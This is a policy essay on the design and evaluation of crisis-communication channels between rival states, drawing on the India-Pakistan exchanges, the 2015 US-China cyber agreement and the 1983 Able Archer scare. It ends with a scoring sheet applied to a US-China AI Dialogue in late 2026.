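Missile-test notices and reactor lists also serve the sender about as much as the receiver. A country that announces a missile test reduces the risk that a rival will mistake it for an attack, and a country that lists a reactor gains a claim to its protection. The channels that were cut off were more one-sided. American officials had often said in public how much they wanted military contact with China, so Beijing could hurt Washington by ending it. India could hurt Pakistan by suspending cooperation on their shared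 rivers, because Pakistan lies downstream and depends on them.

Narrow channels may survive because nobody gains much by cutting them. In April 2025, when India was looking for ways to punish Pakistan short of war, suspending the water treaty was frightening, but withholding a list of approximate locations would have achieved almost nothing. If that is why the exchange has survived, 35 exchanges in a row are good evidence that it is harmless and weaker evidence that it is useful.

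The channels that survived also failed to prevent the fighting. Crisis Group's *India-Pakistan* (2025) suggests that having no way to resolve differences encouraged both sides to use more and more force. Lists, test notices and a hotline between two generals gave the governments no place to argue about terrorism or Kashmir. A designer who wants a channel to last should keep it narrow, but should not expect it to replace the broader talks that governments keep breaking off.

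### Remedies

A clause that forbids suspension may not be enough to keep consultations going, judging by two earlier treaties. New START allowed withdrawal on three months' notice but did not provide for suspension. Russia suspended it anyway, and stayed out after Washington called the suspension legally invalid. The Indus Waters Treaty remains in force until India and Pakistan conclude another treaty to end it, but India put it in abeyance without one.

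A more modest clause might work better. It could require alerts and notices to continue in all circumstances, including armed conflict, but let either side postpone an ordinary session once, by up to 60 days, if it names a new date in writing. A government could then show its anger without breaking the agreement. Or it could hold the meeting as planned but cut the hospitality, as the US Navy did with its Soviet counterparts after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, an approach Winkler calls "saltines and seltzer".

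Fixed dates seem more useful. India and Pakistan exchange lists of their nuclear installations every 1 January, so neither has to propose the exchange and appear to be asking for a favour, and if either stopped, others would notice. New START required two commission sessions a year but left the dates to negotiation, which gave Russia an easy way to delay. A fixed date works best when the task is small, because either side can find a practical reason to postpone a session that needs 30 people and a conference hall.

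Professional operators help with routine messages because nobody senior has to decide whether to send each one. They help less when a message is embarrassing. In March 2022 the Indian military apparently did not use its working hotline to report an accident, perhaps because officers were waiting for political permission or trying to establish the facts. In either case, a standing order would help if it listed the events an officer must report and set a time limit, because calling would then be the safe choice for the officer's career.

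A government is less tempted to cancel a channel that gets little publicity, since it cannot impress the public by ending something the public has never heard of. But a secret channel also has no defenders, and a new administration may drop it without realizing what it has lost. India and Pakistan have found a good compromise, which is to announce their annual exchange but keep its contents secret. The announcement reminds both publics that the arrangement exists and gives them little to argue about.

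When everything else fails, unofficial experts can keep talking, but they cannot speak for a government. Indian and Pakistani participants happened to meet at an unofficial nuclear dialogue in Dubai the day after the missile accident. They discussed crisis communication at length, but Pakistan still had to wait for the Indian government's explanation. Experts are more useful for carrying a proposal to restart official talks.

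A third state can carry official messages between rivals, as the United States did for India and Pakistan in May 2025, but it may not want to. On 8 May Vance called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business", and he changed course only after alarming intelligence arrived the next day. Rivals should therefore ask a third state beforehand, agree on who will answer the phone there, and test the arrangement. Crisis Group prefers a discreet back channel between the Indian and Pakistani leaderships, which would not depend on Washington's attention.

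### The case for letting governments suspend

Some would object that a channel nobody can suspend loses its political value. Cancelling talks is one of the few forms of protest that are visible, reversible and nonviolent. A government that cannot use it may choose sanctions or a military exercise instead. Continuing to meet can also look like acceptance of the other side's conduct. If American officials had held a friendly strategic dialogue with Russia in March 2022, Ukraine and other partners might have doubted American support. And governments that know they can never leave may refuse to join or send officials who have nothing to say.

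This argument is strong for political talks but weak for alerts. A government can refuse a dinner or a summit to show displeasure, but if it refuses to hear that a missile launch was an accident, it puts itself in danger too. So it makes sense to separate the two, letting either side postpone policy sessions while a line for notices and alerts stays open.

The separation will not always hold, because withholding contact is most effective when the other side most wants it. China cancelled military talks in 2022 because Washington cared about them. American officials could make cutting the line less tempting by treating it as a technical service for both countries instead of praising it as a guardrail in every speech.

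### How exposed the AI Dialogue is

By these standards, the US-China AI Dialogue looks more like the channels that broke down. It has no published founding text, no minimum number of meetings and no fixed date beyond the November 2026 exchange, which neither government has clearly confirmed. Two senior politicians run it alongside the trade talks. It began at a heavily publicized summit, and either president could end it with a public remark.

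The AI talks' link to trade is the most immediate danger. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), published the day after the Shenzhen summit, reports that analysts are worried about new American curbs on AI chips, an unfinished tariff deal and shifting politics in Washington. If the trade truce lapses on 10 January 2027, the AI talks could lose their chairs and their venue at the same time. Taiwan is another danger, since Beijing let its nuclear talks with Washington lapse after 2023 over American arms sales to the island.

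A coming leaders' summit gives officials a deadline and makes both governments reluctant to start a quarrel. But after the G20 summit in Florida in mid-December, officials will need a reason to continue the consultations that does not depend on the next presidential visit.

The incident channel is more likely than the dialogue to survive worsening relations if the two governments separate them soon, because a written alert doesn't require a meeting. They could set a day each month for a test message and state in both languages that alerts will continue even if trade or political talks stop. They could also name a third state, perhaps Singapore or Switzerland, to relay messages if the line fails.

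None of this requires a treaty, and the presidents could approve it in Florida before the trade truce runs out. China might still stop answering during a crisis over Taiwan. But its duty officers would have a standing instruction to read the message, and Beijing would have to cancel that instruction deliberately instead of failing to schedule a meeting.

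## Judging whether a mechanism reduced misunderstanding

Bessent wants the AI Dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, but counting its meetings cannot show whether it does. A channel can stay open through every dispute and still leave both governments as wrong about each other as they were at the start.

### Four levels of success

A mechanism can succeed at four levels, and each needs different evidence.

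- Meetings held. An observer needs the date, the names of the two heads of delegation, and confirmation from both governments.
- Messages answered. This takes a log of when each message arrived, who read it, and whether the reply dealt with the question.
- Beliefs corrected. Officials have to write down what they believe before and after the contact, and somebody has to find out later which belief was right.
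- Dangerous events avoided. This takes a believable estimate of what would have happened without the mechanism.

People often confuse a changed belief with a corrected one. Suppose American officials see a 60% chance that Chinese software can raise the alert level of nuclear forces by itself, then lower their estimate to 30% after Chinese officials explain their procedures. Forecasters often score such estimates by squaring the error. If the Americans later learn that the software cannot do this, the talks helped, because their squared error fell from 0.36 to 0.09. But if they learn that it can, the talks misled them, because their squared error rose from 0.16 to 0.49.

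Governments usually report only the meetings, because meetings are easy to document and announcing them reveals nothing secret. Messages are often confidential by agreement. To report a corrected belief, a government has to admit that it was wrong and perhaps reveal how its spies found out. The Standing Consultative Commission's best case, the Soviet silos, took about four years to settle, which is too slow for a minister who wants a result to announce. Officials sometimes claim that a mechanism prevented a crisis, but the officials who say this are usually the ones who ran it.

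### Why the cause is hard to find

Secrecy is the first obstacle, because historians often have only one side's papers and have to guess at the other side's beliefs. Even published records can be withdrawn. In 2025 the State Department removed 15 pages about a 1983 nuclear exercise from an official history it had published four years earlier, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research group that collects declassified documents.

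Relations may also be improving for other reasons. Naval incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 after the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, according to figures of doubtful origin. If the figures are right, the drop was probably not due to chance alone. If incidents happen independently and the true rate had not changed, the probability of a drop that large would be less than one in a million. Incidents tend to come in bunches, since one tense deployment can produce several, but even if they came in groups of five (20 groups in one year and 8 in the other), the probability would be only about 2%.

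The agreement may not have caused this change. The two governments signed it in the same week as the ABM Treaty, when their relations were improving generally. Governments also tend to sign such agreements after unusually bad years, so an ordinary year would look like an improvement. The fleets may also have met less often. If ships met 1,000 times in the first year and 400 times in the second, the incident rate was the same in both years, at one for every ten meetings.

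Some incidents, such as the deliberate Chinese harassment of American surveillance ships that Redden and Saunders describe, have nothing to do with misunderstanding. If China stopped because the ships had left, the number of incidents would fall, but neither side would understand the other any better.

Nuclear scares are too rare for a count of them to show within a few years whether a mechanism works. Suppose serious scares occur at random, once every five years on average. The chance of *t* years without one is then e^(−*t*/5). Even if a new hotline had no effect, there would be a 37% chance of no serious scare in its first five years. The chance of having had none falls to 5% only after about 15 years.

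Even with a good mechanism, a scare would probably occur within 15 years. If the mechanism halved the risk, the chance of avoiding one for that long would be only 22%. Five years without a scare are weak evidence that a mechanism works. They are 61% likely if it halves the risk and 37% likely if it does nothing, so someone who initially thought the two equally likely should end up about 62% confident that it works.

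Comparing countries that signed similar agreements at different times can help. The United States signed a naval agreement with Moscow in 1972, but Britain did not sign its own until 1986. If Soviet ships mostly stopped harassing the Americans after 1972 but went on harassing the British until 1986, the agreement would be a better explanation than a general thaw. Measuring things that happen often also helps. A hotline tested monthly produces a dozen reply times in its first year, so governments can see whether replies are getting faster without waiting for a crisis. Reply times cannot prove that the hotline would prevent a war, but slow ones are a good reason to doubt it.

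### The 2015 cyber agreement

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed on a package much like the 2026 one. They promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime investigations, set up a hotline for problems with those requests, and hold ministerial talks twice a year.

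The intrusion figures that followed looked very good. *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security company FireEye, examined 262 successful break-ins by 72 groups that the company suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. Of these break-ins, 182 were on American networks. FireEye saw more than 70 active intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers thought China was keeping its promise.

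The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement alone does not explain it. Lawfare reads FireEye's chart as showing 60 to 70 active intrusions a month in 2014 and fewer than ten from autumn 2015, which means most of the decline had happened by about the time the presidents met. The steepest drop came in summer 2015, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*. FireEye suggests that somebody may have arranged that drop to avoid bad publicity during Xi's visit.

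FireEye gives three other causes:

- Xi was centralising the armed forces' cyber units and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own purposes.
- Security companies and newspapers had exposed Chinese hacking in detail since early 2013.
- The United States had indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014 and was threatening sanctions in the weeks before the summit.

In MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*, John Carlin, who had led the Justice Department's work on economic espionage, also recalls the indictment. Both Carlin and FireEye have an interest here, because Carlin's department brought the charges and FireEye owned Mandiant, the company behind the best-known exposure. Still, the dates fit their accounts better than they fit the claim that the agreement caused the decline.

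A defender of the agreement could reply that the threats and the negotiation worked together. China may have cut back because it expected to have to promise something, and without a proposed agreement the threats would not have been tied to a clear demand. That is plausible for the summer of 2015, but it does not explain the decline in 2014.

The figures may also overstate the improvement, because FireEye could see only its own clients and sensors and could have missed groups that became stealthier. It concluded that the threat was smaller in volume but "more focused". From September 2015 to June 2016, it still saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan, including firms that made semiconductors or the chemicals used to produce them.

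Intrusion counts cannot show whether China broke the promise, either, because the two governments limited it to theft for commercial advantage and left out ordinary spying. An investigator who finds an intruder often cannot tell which kind it is. Stolen navigation software, for example, could serve an airline's competitor or an air force.

Ministers held three rounds of talks by the end of 2016. The Trump administration then replaced these talks with a new law enforcement dialogue, which met in October 2017 and lapsed. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers with working with China's Ministry of State Security to steal from companies around the world. American officials said the theft broke the 2015 commitment.

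The package therefore did well at producing meetings for about a year. The public record contains little about what the hotline carried. American officials believed they knew who was stealing and wanted it to stop, so the main dispute was never a misunderstanding. The agreement may have helped on one point by making clear which kind of spying Washington would punish. The most relevant warning for the AI Dialogue is that intrusions can fall for a year or two after a summit for reasons that have little to do with it.

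### The Able Archer scare

In November 1983 NATO staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an annual exercise called Able Archer. In the script, wars in the Middle East spread to Europe, Soviet forces used chemical weapons, and NATO answered with nuclear strikes on East European cities and then an all-out attack.

Plenty of channels existed at the time. The hotline, which the Stanley Center (2020) calls the superpowers' first bilateral arms control agreement, was 20 years old. The two governments were meeting in the Standing Consultative Commission and at the naval reviews. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, had received Vice President George Bush in November 1982, and in June 1983 he told a former American ambassador that war might come through miscalculation. Washington also kept Reagan, Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of the exercise so that it would be recognizable as a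 rehearsal.

Some Soviet forces went on alert anyway. General Leonard Perroots, then the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, later wrote that the alert of one Soviet air army included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". He had advised against raising the American alert in response, and he came to think that raising it could have been disastrous. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, said he had seen telegrams suggesting that Moscow feared a real attack.

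American assessments of whether Soviet leaders feared war contradicted each other. A 1984 intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which had interviewed more than 75 people, had "little doubt" that the Soviets were "genuinely worried by Able Archer". It thought the United States might have unintentionally put relations "on a hair trigger".

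The historian Simon Miles makes the most thorough case that the scare did not happen in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), using archives from the Soviet Union's allies and Soviet memoirs and interviews. East German officers knew the script for Able Archer beforehand and wrote that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the situation. The Czechoslovak intelligence report covered the exercise in barely more than a page. The Soviet Politburo had held an emergency meeting after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner that September, but at its first meeting after Able Archer it discussed only domestic business. The KGB's project for detecting a surprise attack, which Gordievsky named as the source of the alarm, was still in development, and officials did not settle its list of 292 warning signs until 1986.

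Miles (2021) argues in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* that the judgements of American officers cannot settle what Soviet leaders believed. This is a fair criticism of the 1990 board, but his own evidence also has gaps, because the KGB's archives remain closed to most scholars and retired generals may not want to admit they were afraid. In response, the National Security Archive cites a Soviet General Staff article from February 1984, which said that NATO's 1983 exercises had been difficult to distinguish from preparations for a large attack.

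The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. The National Security Archive (2018) accepts that there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch but argues that the risk of miscalculation had grown. Miles has the better evidence about the leaders in Moscow but is less convincing about the air units in East Germany and Poland. The danger there would have depended on what local commanders did if the Americans had also gone on alert.

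Neither side gives the official channels much credit. If Soviet officers stayed calm, one reason was that they were listening to NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order. East Germany also had a spy at NATO headquarters, who reported no preparations for war. The Soviets could check these sources themselves, unlike an American assurance.

American beliefs are also hard to reconstruct. In 1988 Reagan's former national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, recalled that the president thought the Soviets were either strangely paranoid or faking fear to influence him. But a week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so paranoid about an attack that "we ought to tell them" nobody intended one. He had just talked with his secretary of state about setting up channels to Moscow. In this case, better communication may have been more a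 result of the scare, real or not, than a cause of its easing.

More than 40 years later, nobody can say with confidence whether the two sides came close to disaster in 1983. Evaluators of the AI Dialogue may have to wait as long if they rely on the archives.

### What researchers have found

Research on confidence-building measures is better at explaining when rivals sign agreements than at showing what the agreements achieve.

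The 1972 naval agreement has the strongest reputation. A US Navy instruction, quoted by FAS, says it "greatly reduced friction". Pedrozo, who opposed a similar agreement with China, wrote that it had "all but eliminated" unsafe conduct for forty years, but that claim is too strong given the Black Sea collisions of 1988. Anthony and colleagues reviewed naval arrangements in Europe and Asia in 2023 and thought it unclear how effective the current ones would be.

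These are judgements from experience. *Confidence-building measures* (Ling, 2012), a Stanford University doctoral thesis, describes its study of the naval agreement as the first quantitative test of whether the agreement reduced dangerous incidents. Officials had been praising the agreement for four decades by then.

Ling also built a mathematical model of agreements to give notice of events such as missile tests. In the model, a government gains from exploiting its rival's trust and loses from an accident. This trade-off makes notices possible and informative. By that logic, two governments might send honest notices about escaped AI agents but not about a planned cyberattack.

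The broadest data come from the University of Tübingen's *Dataset on Confidence-Building Measures*, which covers 303 treaties and international organisations among rival states from 1945 to 2006. It spans 125 rivalries and has 5,959 observations, each covering one pair of states in one year, according to the *CBM Dataset Manual*.

The size is impressive, but the researchers rated each measure on a five-point scale of *expected* effectiveness, based on its wording. A government can sign a well-designed agreement and ignore it. Even if pairs of states with highly rated measures fought less, the reason might be that friendlier rivals sign stronger agreements. Ling's statistical work found several conditions that make rivals more likely to sign, and researchers who ignored them could easily mistake their effects for the agreement's.

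Research on crisis lines mostly consists of case studies. Gottemoeller and Zhukov's work on the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, for example, combines message counts with two episodes. A well-documented episode can be better evidence than a large dataset if it shows that a message arrived and changed a decision, but researchers tend to hear about the successes.

Simple before-and-after claims deserve more suspicion. In 2018 Armenia and Azerbaijan opened a crisis hotline, and GlobalNET's *Armenia and Azerbaijan Implement Crisis Hotline in Wake of RSSC SG Recommendation* linked it to a decline in ceasefire violations. The article quotes a co-chair of the unofficial study group that had recommended the hotline, who called it "a sensational step". But Armenia's new prime minister had agreed on the hotline in person with Azerbaijan's president, and the better relations that produced it may also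 have reduced the violations. In 2020 the two countries fought a six-week war.

Critics can also point to Europe, where governments developed confidence-building measures largely because large military exercises frightened them. *Is security still the chiefest enemy* (2024), a historical study of those measures, finds that exercises remained a point of conflict. A government that is notified of an exercise may still dislike having a neighbour's army practise next to its border.

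This literature supports the modest claims that some messages have calmed particular situations and that some practices have stopped after complaints. It offers much less support for the claim that these mechanisms make war between rivals less likely, though such wars are so rare that a real effect could easily go unnoticed.

### A scoring sheet, applied to the AI Dialogue

The sheet lists two signs for each level. An outsider can check most of them, and a government can check the rest from its own files. The last column shows where the US-China AI Dialogue and its incident channel stood in early December 2026.

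| Level | Sign | US-China AI Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings held | Both governments confirm the same session | Partly. Both confirm the September exchange in New York, but not a separate November round |
| Meetings held | The next session has a public date | No |
| Messages answered | Each side has named an office and agreed on which events to report | Not in public. EconoTimes found no word on staffing in mid-November |
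| Messages answered | A person replies to tests and real alerts within the agreed time | Cannot yet be scored, with no published time limit or reported message |
| Beliefs corrected | Both sides use one definition of the main terms | No. Washington writes "SI" and Beijing "AI" |
| Beliefs corrected | A government drops a suspicion after an explanation that it could check | Cannot yet be scored |
| Dangerous events avoided | The affected government hears about an incident sooner than in similar cases without a channel | Cannot yet be scored, with no reported incident between the two countries since September |
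| Dangerous events avoided | During an incident, a government holds back a military step because of a message | Cannot yet be scored |

Evaluators should look for the furthest entry down the sheet that the evidence supports, rather than add the entries up. Ten meetings would not make up for one unanswered alert, and a total would tempt officials to hold more meetings. For the AI Dialogue, the furthest supported entry is one confirmed exchange, which is not a bad result for a body less than three months old.

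The governments could easily improve two of the poor marks by announcing a date for the next session and settling the "SI" and "AI" wording. Improving the marks for messages would take more work, but officials could have the first test results within a few months of naming the two offices.

To judge whether governments hear of incidents sooner, evaluators need a baseline, such as the months Australia waited to hear of the Medicare breach. If a similar intrusion reached a Chinese network in 2027 and Beijing heard within a day, that would be encouraging, but it would not prove that the channel helped, because the company might have improved its monitoring after the Australian case. Evaluators could check how quickly the same company told countries without a channel.

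Corrected beliefs are the hardest to score from outside, so each government should score its own privately. Before the next session, each delegation could write down ten factual claims about the other side, such as that its government can order a company to shut down an AI agent within an hour, and give each a probability. The delegation would seal the list, record revised probabilities after the session, and score both sets a year later using the claims it had been able to check. Ten claims are too few for a reliable average, but officials would at least see which explanations from the session had misled them.

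They should also record the claims on which they did not change their minds. If the Americans were 90% sure of something both before and after the talks, they may already have been right, or they may not have believed what they heard.
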